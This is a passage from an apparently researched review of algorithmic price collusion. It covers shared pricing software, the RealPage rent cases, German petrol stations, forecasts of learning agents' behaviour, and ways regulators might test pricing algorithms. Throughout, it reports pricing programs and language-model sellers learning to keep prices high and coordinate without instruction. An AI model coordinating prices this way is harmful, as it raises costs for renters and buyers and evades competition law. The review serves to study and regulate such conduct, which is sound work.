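| Payoffs of the game | Can reverse the effect of exploration | Can reverse the effects of a shared model and of observation |
| Similar agents | Often favour high prices | Help agents make the same choice, but hinder them when they must differ |
| Seeing others' actions | Often raises prices | Helps or harms, depending on the game |
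| More agents | Usually lower prices | Reduce success in the guessing game, but make the chosen word more certain |
| More randomness | No consistent effect | Reduces agreement, but helps in the guessing game |
| Prompt wording | Can change prices greatly | Changes agents' behaviour, with mixed effects on success |
| Initial preferences | Can determine the final price | Can be amplified or reversed by the group |

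The payoffs are the most consistent predictor, because they determine whether agents need to act alike. Pricing resembles a matching game, since sellers earn high joint profits when they all price high. This may be why similarity helps both sellers and agents looking for a focal point. Sellers who collude by dividing up customers or taking turns to win auctions have to act differently from one another. Sharing a model could make this kind of collusion harder, though none of these experiments tests that prediction.

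Patience and punishment have no role in the focal-point games, since those games last one round and both players want to match. Counterfactual updating has no direct counterpart in the language-model experiments, because the models' weights stay fixed. Pricing studies, in turn, have no close equivalent of crowding on a grid, or of the identity numbers and personas that help otherwise identical agents take different roles.

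## Shared models, shared data and evidence from real markets

Many firms buy their pricing software, so rivals can end up with similar agents without planning to. For example, two landlords on the same street might set rents with software from the same supplier. Rivals may share a model, a pool of data or a supplier, and any of these can align their prices without the firms communicating.

- They may run separate copies of one program or language model. Both copies respond in the same way to the same market news, and both make the same mistakes.
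- They may pool their data. Each landlord's program then learns from the other's leases, including rents that the other never published.
- They may have a common supplier that decides what the software aims for. It can set each rent to maximise that landlord's own profit or the combined profit of all its customers.

RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software, has offered landlords all three together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The two sellers that Bertrand and colleagues studied shared even more, since a single table held everything both had learned.

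### Copies of one model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Errors are more similar between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Rivals that buy from different developers may therefore still share errors, and may share more of them as models improve.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even without a shock that affects everyone at once. For instance, if two employers hire from the same ranking of applicants, the one that chooses second has no independent assessment of the remaining applicants. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in an auction experiment that deployments of one language model bid more alike than different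 models did (*Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, 2026).

Similar errors don't necessarily lead to high prices. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, a seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. At the competitive price of 0.40, each seller earns 0.144. If both use a model that sets the price too high, at 0.50, each earns 0.165. If the rival has an accurate model instead, it charges 0.43, and the seller charging 0.50 earns only 0.145. But if both use a model that sets the price too low, at 0.30, each earns 0.117. To predict high prices, an outsider would need to know the direction of the model's errors as well as who uses it.

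### Pooled data

A seller can use pooled data to estimate the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. RealPage has said that its software uses aggregated, anonymised rents to do this. Demand is less elastic when every building raises its rent than when only one does, because tenants have fewer alternatives. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 3.26 for a typical building and 1.30 for all the apartment buildings in its data together.

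Under a standard formula, the most profitable margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity, which gives 31% with the first figure and 77% with the second. The formula exaggerates the difference for real software, because elasticities change as rents rise and the users of one program own only some of the buildings. Still, a supplier could use the same pooled data for either calculation, so you can't tell from a list of inputs which one the supplier performs.

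Software could also arrive at the group's elasticity by accident. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to RealPage's code, conjecture that the software might ignore how rivals react, or run price experiments on clusters of buildings instead of single ones.

Better information can change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a way to separate this effect from that of collusion. They calculate which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords did not collude, whatever information they shared. Rents that no plausible cost can explain would suggest that landlords punish one another for undercutting.

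### A supplier's incentives

A firm that writes its own pricing program profits from using it, while a supplier profits from selling its program to others. Harrington (2024) models the consequences of this difference in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*. In his model, many firms sell similar products, and demand changes faster than they can adjust their prices. The supplier's software can follow demand, so it is worth buying even if a firm's rivals don't have it.

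The average price that the supplier chooses depends on how firms decide to adopt its software. If they agree to adopt together, each compares a market where the whole group has the software with one where nobody does. The supplier can then charge the highest fee by maximising the group's joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

If each firm decides alone, it compares using the software with staying out while its rivals use it. Suppose a firm's average sales are 10 − its own price + half the average price in the market, and each unit costs 2. The competitive price is 8, at which each firm earns 36. If all its rivals used software that charged 9 on average, a firm would earn 38.5 by joining them and 39.1 by staying out and charging 8.25. A high average price therefore makes the software less attractive, so the supplier keeps the average at 8 and earns its fee by adjusting prices as demand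 changes.

Harrington's formulas give the following average prices for this example.

| Share of firms that adopt | All firms, if they adopt independently | Adopters, if they agree to adopt | Non-adopters, if the others agree to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.00 | 8.44 | 8.03 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 9.02 | 8.15 |
| 75% | 8.00 | 9.84 | 8.37 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 11.00 | – |

### A test for an agreement to adopt

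Harrington's main test for an unlawful agreement is whether the adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that have adopted. He considers two other signs less reliable. Non-adopters' prices should rise too, but these firms may take time to react. Adopters should also charge more than non-adopters, but they may not if low-cost firms are the most likely to adopt.

To run the main test, an authority needs to know which firms adopted and what they charged, and adoption must vary over time or between places. Differences between firms can bias the result. For instance, if high-cost firms adopt first, the average price may fall as others join, even though there is an agreement.

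The test also assumes that firms and their software reach an equilibrium, an assumption Harrington himself calls heroic. If independently adopted programs fell into spurious collusion, as simulated agents often do, prices could rise with adoption without any agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim also object that a supplier may want to recommend coordinated prices, because customers are more likely to stay if their profits grow as more landlords join.

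Harrington points out that a supplier could coordinate adoption by selling the software only once enough firms have signed up, or by lowering the fee as more firms join. The terms of sale may be more informative than the code, so someone inspecting a pricing program before its release should also ask for the contract.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time, and websites and apps publish them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study the effect of pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Their data cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

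There is no public list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for breaks in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

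Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would, because a brand's head office may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to that station's local market. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

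The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. Adoption raised margins by about 9% overall, and by 38% in two-station markets where both adopted. A 2024 talk by Ershov, announced by MSI (2024), puts the increase at 30% in markets where all stations adopted. In every version, however, margins rise only where stations have rivals and all of them adopt.

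The timing suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Ten price changes a day add up to 3,650 in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods that Q-learners needed in the 2020 simulations. If the software learned to coordinate, it must have learned much faster than those agents or started with extensive prior training. Clark and Ershov report that such programs first train on historical data.

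In markets where all stations had adopted, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. This could make undercutting unprofitable. The researchers used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption, so some of this change follows from how they defined an adopter, but that can't explain why stations responded differently to cuts and rises.

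Harrington cites the study as a successful application of his test, since adopters charged more when more of their rivals had adopted. But his test is for firms that buy from the same supplier, and the researchers couldn't see which program each station used. A common supplier might have coordinated the prices, or separate programs might have learned to coordinate. The study supports a forecast that margins will rise when all local rivals in a similar market automate their pricing, but it can't show which design feature is responsible.

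### US apartment rents

Calder-Wang and Kim could observe which software landlords used. They collected the names of adopters from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media, and combined this list with annual rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the managers of about a quarter of the buildings had adopted pricing software. These managers included all 20 of the largest management companies. Until the end of 2017, nearly all adopters used either RealPage's YieldStar or a rival product called Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage then bought LRO but continued to run it separately.

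The researchers first compared adopters with other landlords in the same market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The software therefore helped landlords respond to demand. An investigator who looked only at the recovery could have mistaken the higher rents and vacancies for collusion.

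Next, they compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Stronger demand would normally raise both rents and occupancy. The number of buildings that used the other software made no significant difference. Higher costs could still explain the pattern, so the researchers formally tested how landlords set their margins.

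This test uses estimates of tenants' demand in ten cities. The researchers calculated two margins for each building, one assuming that its owner maximises only its own profit and the other assuming that all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Subtracting each margin from the rent gives two estimates of the building's cost. If an assumption is correct, the unexplained part of the cost estimate based on it should be unrelated to factors that affect only the margin, such as how similar nearby buildings are to this one.

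| Comparison | Period | Test statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users: joint or own profit | 2009–2017 | 2.93 | Favours joint profit |
| LRO users: joint or own profit | 2009–2017 | 2.67 | Favours joint profit |
| All RealPage customers after the purchase: joint or own profit | 2018–2019 | 1.48 | Inconclusive |
| YieldStar and LRO users: coordination between the two groups | 2009–2017 | Below 1.96 | Inconclusive |

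A value above 1.96 is statistically significant, so the evidence favours coordination among users of the same product but does not establish coordination between users of different ones. However, the test compares only two models, and the real behaviour could differ from both. The result also depends on the demand estimates, which have changed between versions of the study. The 2024 version put the typical building's elasticity at 4.79 instead of 3.26.

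The difference between the two margins averaged about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. For 4.2 million apartments, that comes to $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates the cost to renters using the elasticities from the 2024 version, so it is not an independent check.

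Calder-Wang and Kim knew who used which software, so they could go further than the petrol study, but they still can't say how the coordination arose. The supplier might have programmed it, the software might have learned it, or it might have resulted from poor estimates of demand. These explanations would call for different remedies.

### The RealPage cases

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans cartels only if independent parties have made an agreement. In 2026, the legal scholar Hovenkamp distinguished two arrangements. If landlords send data to a supplier and get aggregated information back, they are exchanging information, which is often legal. If each landlord also commits to charging the recommended rent, the supplier is at the centre of a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the landlords never talk to one another.

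Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court did not treat the case as straightforward price fixing, which is illegal regardless of its effects. It noted, among other reasons, that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had not fully delegated pricing to the software and could not enforce the scheme. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay into a fund of $359,925,000, according to the settlement website run by Angeion Group. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved the settlement.

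The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. As Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, the settlement included no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. It instead restricts how the software works. Summaries by MLex (2025) and National Mortgage Professional list these terms, among others:

- RealPage must not use competitors' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent.
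- It may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- Its models must not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices between competing users.
- It must stop conducting surveys to collect sensitive market information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The settlement required court approval after a public comment period, and Hovenkamp now describes it as a consent decree. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. In July 2026, the Justice Department negotiated another decree with Willow Bridge, a large property manager. According to Hovenkamp, this decree also prohibits landlords from exchanging sensitive pricing information when they are able to discuss prices with one another.

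Courts don't always find an agreement when rivals share software. In *Gibson*, a 2025 case about hotels, a federal appeals court found none, although the hotels followed the software's recommendations most of the time and could let it set prices automatically. Hovenkamp thinks the decision is wrong.

States can set stricter rules. California's antitrust law now prohibits distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt the recommended price. The law is already being used against software that recommends fuel prices based on data from competing petrol stations and can send those prices directly to the pumps. Hovenkamp expects that the law would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That seems less certain if a case depends on coercion, because the hotels in *Gibson* were free to reject the recommendations.

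### Evidence for the restricted features

These rules apply to what a program uses and does, so an authority can check compliance before prices rise. Their effect on prices depends on whether they target the right features.

The evidence for restricting nonpublic data is mixed. Hiding the rival's price tended to lower prices in experiments with language-model sellers, including the one in which only one seller lacked the data. But margins rose in the German petrol market, where prices are public. The case for the restriction is also weakened because the test favoured joint profit for users of both YieldStar and LRO, although the Justice Department acknowledged in its complaint, which Calder-Wang and Kim quote, that LRO doesn't need the same type and quantity of competitors' nonpublic data as YieldStar. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, objected to the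 settlement on similar grounds, telling Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!"

Neither field study tests the 12-month rule. Old data are less useful for reacting to a rival's latest rent, so the rule could make it harder to detect and punish undercutting. It would do less to prevent coordination based on the group's elasticity, which a supplier could estimate from last year's leases.

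Some indirect evidence supports the limit on geographic detail. The link between shared software and high rents was clearest across census tracts, which are small areas, and weaker across ZIP codes. A model without local detail may therefore be less able to raise rents where many neighbours use the same software. But the limit could also raise rents if the software estimates demand from rents that rise together across a state, because it may then underestimate how readily tenants would move to another building.

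Limits on rent decreases have a more direct effect on prices. If demand first justifies a $30 increase and then a $30 decrease, a program that blocks half of the decrease leaves the rent $15 above where it started. An inspector can find such a rule in the code without knowing how the program learns. Removing the rule would not stop a program from learning to coordinate in some other way.

California's focus on coercion fits Harrington's model. When every firm in the example charges the joint-profit price of 11, each earns 40.5. A firm that ignored the recommendation and charged 8.75 would earn 45.6, so the supplier may need some way to make its customers follow its recommendations. But landlords reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of RealPage's recommendations, and many may have done so because it was convenient, in which case a ban on coercion would not affect them.

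None of the RealPage terms would affect rivals that use the same general-purpose language model without sharing data or a pricing supplier. Neither field study covers such firms, because the petrol data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019.

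## Forecasts made before training, and how they turned out

Rules that restrict particular features of pricing software are based on the assumption that those features lead to high prices. Most of the evidence for such links comes from researchers who explained results after seeing them, which is risky because almost any result has a plausible explanation. Longer memory, for instance, may raise prices by letting sellers punish undercutting, or lower them by making sellers' tables too large to learn. A forecast that researchers write down before training can turn out to be wrong, so its success is stronger evidence. Keppo and colleagues, for example, derived two predictions about language-model sellers from theory, and prices moved in the predicted directions but not to the predicted levels.

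### Twelve predictions about learning predators

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators to chase two prey on small grids. They varied the agents' speed and stamina and compared two ways of training a team. Independent Q-learning gives each agent a table of values for its own five actions, while central Q-learning gives each team one table for all 25 combinations of its two members' actions. Central Q-learning might seem likely to help predators hunt together.

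Whether a shared table of values helps two predators coordinate can depend on how they use it to choose actions. Suppose each predator can flank, chase or wait. The table gives 10 if both flank, 6 if at least one chases and neither flanks, and 0 otherwise. In the study's main version of central Q-learning, each predator averages the value of each of its actions over its partner's three possible actions. Flanking averages 3.3 and chasing averages 4, so both predators chase. In a variant called joint execution, the team chooses the pair of actions with the highest value in the table, so both flank.

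Atif and colleagues count a pair of predators as coordinating if the two gain more from hunting together than from hunting with random partners, and if they catch prey together, or from opposite sides, more often than random predators do. Before measuring this on trained agents, the researchers time-stamped twelve predictions and the rules for scoring them. An effect counted only if it had the same direction in at least 8 of 10 seeds, was statistically significant and reached a minimum size. A prediction counted as refuted if the opposite effect met these conditions.

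| Prediction for the 5×5 grid | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Joint execution raises coordination scores when prey are faster | Supported |
| Speed and stamina affect coordination differently under the two methods | Supported |
| The prey's learning method changes how much predators coordinate | Supported |
| Central learners coordinate more than independent ones, but capture more slowly | Partly supported (slower capture only) |
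| Central learners coordinate no more than independent ones | Not supported |
| Independent learners depend more on their usual partner | Not supported |
| Trained predators coordinate little, whatever their method | Narrowly refuted |
| Predators coordinate more when slower than their prey | Refuted |
| Predators coordinate more when stamina is limited | Refuted |
| Faster prey keep further apart | Refuted |
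| Speed reverses the ranking of the methods without changing coordination | Refuted |

Atif and colleagues say they left out the result of the twelfth prediction, which concerned an 8×8 grid at an earlier training budget. They made the predictions before measuring coordination but probably after some of the training, since the last prediction in the table assumes a reversal in capture times that they seem to have known about.

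Two of the three successful predictions state only that a factor matters, not in which direction. These are easier to satisfy and don't help someone who wants to know whether agents trained under a given design will coordinate. The predictions about slow predators and limited stamina gave a direction, and both were wrong. Predators caught prey together most often when the two sides were equally fast and least often when the prey were faster. Limited stamina reduced joint captures in 11 of 12 comparisons.

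Some verdicts also depend on how the researchers scored a prediction. One prediction was that central learners would coordinate "no more" than independent ones, and they did catch prey together less often in all 12 comparisons. It still failed because the researchers scored it as a claim of no difference. The prediction of little coordination failed because of two cases out of 24, and both disappeared when the agents always took their best move instead of moving at random 10% of the time.

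The prediction about joint execution was the only successful one with a clear direction. With faster prey and unlimited stamina, joint execution cut the average capture time from 40.8 to 23.7 steps. But on the 8×8 grid it made predators 6 to 15% slower, probably because the larger table was mostly empty. In 80 to 94% of the situations they met, the predators had never tried the combination of actions their table rated best, compared with 14 to 27% on the small grid. Untried combinations had the highest values because all values started at zero and most rewards were negative.

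The results on the larger grid also depended on an easily overlooked detail, the rule for choosing among actions of equal value. In the usual implementation, independent learners take the first action on the list and central learners pick at random. With these rules, independent learners finished sooner in five of six settings when each method played itself. When both methods picked at random, central learners finished sooner in five of six. The first action on the list was a move to the right, so agents that always chose it in a tie tended to move the same way, which looked like teamwork by one of the study's measures.

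### Predicting how long high prices last

Xu and Zhao proved that two Q-learners without memory eventually compete if both keep experimenting at a small constant rate. They then built a model to predict how long this takes. It treats the sellers as a walker who starts L steps away from the competitive outcome. After each experiment, the walker moves one step closer with probability p, moves one step back with probability q, or stays put. If p and q differ, the expected number of experiments is

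L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1]

The waiting time depends above all on whether p is larger than q, as these examples show.

| Steps to competition (L) | p = 0.5, q = 0.4 | p = 0.4, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 experiments | 4,087 experiments |
| 40 | 360 experiments | about 376,000 experiments |

To connect the walk to a seller's settings, Xu and Zhao split the learning rate α into α(1 − δ) and αδ, where δ is the discount factor. The second part pulls a price's estimate towards the highest estimate in the table, so it has no effect when the seller charges its top-rated price. When the seller tries another price, the second part can raise that price's estimate even if the price earns little. Xu and Zhao therefore assume that the first part determines L, while the second part and the exploration rule determine p and q.

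With α at 0.1, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the first part from 0.05 to 0.01 and raises the second from 0.05 to 0.09. The walk gets longer and the walker moves back more often, which is why high prices last much longer among patient sellers.

The researchers simulated a market with identical goods and 100 prices, averaging 100 runs for each of many settings of the two parts. They then fitted L, p and q to the logarithms of the simulated waiting times. They left out settings that took too long to simulate, so the fit excludes the cases in which high prices last longest.

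Xu and Zhao predicted new cases from two patterns in the fitted values. Log L falls almost linearly as the log of the first part rises, and p and q change roughly linearly with the second part. They extended these lines to settings outside the original range and ran new simulations in which both sellers explored at random. In their plots, the predicted waiting times are close to those in the new simulations.

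The model also explains why a lower learning rate can bring competition sooner. Lowering α lengthens the walk, but it also makes steps back less likely. Once p exceeds q, the waiting time grows in proportion to L instead of exponentially, so it can drop sharply. If α falls further, the walk keeps getting longer and the waiting time rises again. When δ is low, p overtakes q while the walk is still short, so the drop is too small to notice.

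This is a forecast for settings not used to build the model, but they all belong to one game and one algorithm. Someone with a seller's code can read α, δ and the exploration rule from it, but would still need simulations of the same market at other settings to predict a waiting time from them. The model predicts when high prices end, but not how high they are until then.

A theory can match simulations at the settings its developers tried and fail at others. Banchio and Mantegazza's smoothed theory of the prisoner's dilemma matched simulations at their main settings, and it implies that the discount factor does not affect how often sellers cooperate. But when Xu and Zhao lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01, cooperation fell substantially in games where the reward for cooperating was only moderate.

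### Choosing the best design for a team

Predicting which of several designs will do best can be easier than predicting how well each will do. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. The others used a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. The study covered 260 configurations of model, design and benchmark, on tasks such as financial research and software engineering.

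A statistical model fitted to these results explained only 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out data (cross-validated R² = 0.373), but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a model that used only the agents' capability was right 54% of the time.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. Designs A and B each attempt an easy task and a hard one.

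| Task | Design | Actual success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 70% | 50% |
| Easy | B | 60% | 45% |
| Hard | A | 30% | 50% |
| Hard | B | 20% | 45% |

The predictions explain only 3% of the variation, because they don't capture the large difference between the tasks. But they correctly rank design A above design B on both tasks.

The best design changed with the task, which made it harder to predict. Teams with a coordinator raised the average success rate in financial research from 35% to 63%, but in a game that required planning a sequence of steps, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

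Information available before any team had run accounted for much of what the model explained. In the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a simpler model that used only the agents' capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. Adding the single agent's success rate and measurements of how the teams interacted raised this only to 0.373. The preprint calls this improvement substantial, but the figures suggest that the interaction measurements did little to improve predictions of success rates.

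Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. They report that this rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark used for validation (94%). A rule of never adding agents would probably have scored well too, because on one of the two benchmarks every kind of team did worse on average than the single agent. The researchers call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

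These forecasts concern team performance, not tacit coordination. The agents share a goal, and in three of the four kinds of team they exchange messages. Capability may also predict cooperation less well than it predicts task completion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* reports that OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result when told to maximise group revenue, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

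A regulator could still use the same approach to rank pricing algorithms by risk without predicting exact prices. It would need to test the ranking in markets not used to fit the model. Even among the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, success rates were hard to predict on a benchmark left out of the fit. In pricing, Deng and colleagues found that DQN kept prices higher than PPO in some markets but not in others.

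### Early warnings from prices

Prices from a running system can provide information that its code does not, but collecting them requires letting the system run, so any warning comes later than one from inspecting the design.

In the 2024 Mannheim dissertation *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, Schlechtinger studied three sellers trained with PPO in a simulated market. The sellers learned to raise their prices step by step and then drop them sharply, in a cycle of about 12 or 13 periods. Schlechtinger trained a decision tree, a simple prediction program, to forecast whether a seller's next price would be lower, the same or higher. The tree used only the current price and the time, and 98.6% of its forecasts were correct.

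This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing that prices would rise would have been right 92.3% of the time. In a test on successive stretches of training, accuracy rose from 82.5% to nearly 100% as the sellers settled into their cycle.

The dissertation concludes that convergence to a collusive outcome can be "accurately anticipated". But the program in the experiment predicts a seller's next move, not whether prices will end up high. Schlechtinger chose market settings that consistently led to high prices, so the program had no competitive runs to distinguish from high-priced ones. Predictable prices aren't necessarily collusive, since sellers that always charge the competitive price are perfectly predictable. A test of early warning would use the first part of each run to forecast its final price level and include new runs that end competitively.

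Someone who can see what the agents have learned can sometimes give a stronger warning. For example, Chica and colleagues derived conditions under which lock-in is certain. An outsider who sees only the prices cannot check those conditions.

### When learning never settles

Some learning agents never settle, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast their behaviour. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player keeps a score for every move. In each round, the player shrinks every score by a fixed fraction, then adds what that move would have earned against the rival's current mix of moves. The player then chooses higher-scoring moves more often.

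The fraction by which scores shrink each round determines how long a player's memory is. If it is 10%, a payoff from ten rounds ago keeps 35% of its original weight. If it is 1%, the payoff keeps 90%. Play tended to settle when memory was short and one player's gain was the other's loss. When memory was long and the players' payoffs were unrelated, play often became cyclical or chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths no longer resemble each other, even though the rules involve no chance.

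Galla and Farmer argue that the type of behaviour is still predictable. It depends mainly on how fast the players forget, how strongly they favour high-scoring moves, and how their payoffs are related. Near the boundary between settling and chaos, the particular payoffs matter too. So someone could forecast that play will be chaotic even if they couldn't forecast the moves.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to larger groups. As the number of players grows, the range of settings in which play always settles at a single point shrinks towards nothing. Chaos becomes more common if the players' payoffs tend to conflict, while more settings have several points where play can settle if the payoffs tend to rise together.

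These results assume random payoffs and a very large number of moves. The researchers relied on theory for the largest games because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. Pricing games have much more structure, since similar prices earn similar profits and sellers can all gain when prices rise together. In the 2020 pricing simulations, nearly all pairs of Q-learners settled. The chaos results therefore don't imply that pricing programs will behave chaotically.

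They do show that counterfactual updating, which the players in both studies use, does not guarantee stability. It leads sellers to the competitive price in several simple pricing games, but in a complicated game it may not lead to any fixed outcome.

### Why averages can remain predictable

A long-run average can be easy to predict even when the individual values are not. For example, if you repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), two starting numbers that differ by a millionth typically lead to unrelated values after about 20 steps. Yet the long-run average is 0.5 for almost any starting number.

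This works because the path keeps visiting the same range of values in the same proportions, wherever it starts. Something similar may hold for chaotic learning. In their simulations, Sanders and colleagues did not see different starting points lead to different chaotic patterns in the same game. Banchio and Mantegazza found that their smoothed pricing system could be chaotic while its long-run averages stayed much the same.

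When a system has several resting points, each run stays at the one it reaches, so the run's average depends on how it started. A forecast can then give the share of runs that end at each point, like the shares Siegieda found for each final price. These shares are more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow an algorithm in thousands of markets than to someone who wants to know what two particular shops will charge.

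In large groups, chance can average out within a single run, which is why Flint and colleagues could predict a large group's choice of word from one model's responses to every possible memory. A simpler theory that used only the model's first preference did much worse. This theory fitted Phi better than any other model, but even Phi's results differed strongly from the theory's predictions for five of eleven word pairs.

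An average is also a poor guide if the system is still changing. Sanders and colleagues saw some runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, especially when players had long memories and weakly aligned payoffs. An average taken over only the early part of such a run would look stable but be of little use for predicting where play ends.

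## Inspecting the design compared with testing behaviour

A competition authority can judge a pricing program by reading it or by running it. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposed a legal scheme that would use both methods. He argues that US law targets communication between firms because courts cannot observe a manager's strategy. A program's strategy, however, can in principle be examined, so Harrington would prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, even where the firms never made an agreement.

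An authority could look for these properties by inspecting the code, which Harrington calls static testing. It could also use dynamic testing, which means feeding the program different prices, costs and demand conditions and recording the prices it sets.

Harrington would apply the prohibition to pricing rules, which assign a price to each situation, and not to the learning algorithms that produce them. Static testing in his sense therefore examines more than the training setup. For a Q-learner, the inspector would read the table of learned values, which depend on training. With two prices and one round of memory, only 16 rules are possible, so the inspector could look up the rule. For deep learning, Harrington doubts that reading the code helps, because nobody can trace how the network's numbers produce a particular price. He concludes that static testing is unlikely to work well in practice.

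In a market with two sellers and two prices, Harrington would ban any rule that bases a seller's price on its rival's past prices. He warns against such a ban in real markets, where a seller may need its rivals' prices to estimate its own demand.

### Judging a prohibition by its errors

Harrington assesses a prohibition by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of flagging a collusive algorithm / chance of flagging a competitive algorithm

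A rule that flags 80% of collusive algorithms and 20% of competitive ones has a ratio of 4 between the two rates. A rule that flags 10% and 1% has a ratio of 10 but misses 90% of collusive algorithms, which is why Harrington advises against simply maximising the ratio. The share of flagged algorithms that are collusive also depends on how common collusion is. If 5% of algorithms collude, only about 17% of those the first rule flags are collusive.

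He proposes a research programme for finding good rules:

1. Simulate markets with various learning algorithms and conditions, and record which runs end at competitive prices and which end above them.
2. Inspect or test the resulting pricing rules for properties that appear in the high-priced runs but not in the competitive ones.
3. Repeat the simulations with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay undistorted.

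The programme can succeed only if the properties that promote collusion differ from those that make pricing software useful. Harrington expects that they do. He argues, for instance, that price experiments help a seller learn about demand and probably make coordination harder. Later evidence is less favourable to his view. Identical UCB sellers keep prices high because they experiment at the same time.

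### A worked example with seven learners

Bichler and colleagues' round robin of seven learners allows a small trial of the method, with two changes to Harrington's definitions. The rules below classify learning algorithms instead of pricing rules, and "collusive" means only that prices stayed above the competitive range. Harrington defines collusion by rewards and punishments, which would exclude UCB because it does not use its rival's price.

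When each learner faced a copy of itself, only UCB kept prices high. An authority that flagged every learner whose update uses the rival's price would miss UCB and flag FTRL, full-information regret matching and weighted fictitious play, all of which priced competitively. It would flag 0 of 1 collusive learners and 3 of 6 competitive ones, so the ratio of the first rate to the second would be 0. Flagging at random would give a ratio of about 1.

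PPO is harder to classify. It passes this rule because it learns from its own profit. But in the round robin, PPO set each price using information that included the rival's price, so it would fail a rule against any use of that price. In other experiments by Bichler and colleagues, PPO had inputs for rivals' prices, but they stayed inactive because no seller could observe its rival. An inspector who found such inputs in the code would still have to check whether sellers in the market can observe rivals' prices.

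A rule about randomness fits the results better. UCB always chooses by formula, adding a bonus of α√(log t / n) to a price's average profit, where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the seller has tried that price, and α sets the size of the bonus. Flagging learners that never choose at random catches UCB and only one of the six competitive learners, weighted fictitious play, for a ratio of 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6. Weighted fictitious play doesn't experiment, so a narrower rule against experimenting without randomness would flag only UCB.

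The ratios change again if a learner counts as collusive when prices stayed high in any of its pairings. PPO and weighted fictitious play then count as collusive along with UCB.

| Flag a learner if | Learners flagged | Ratio, self-play only | Ratio, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
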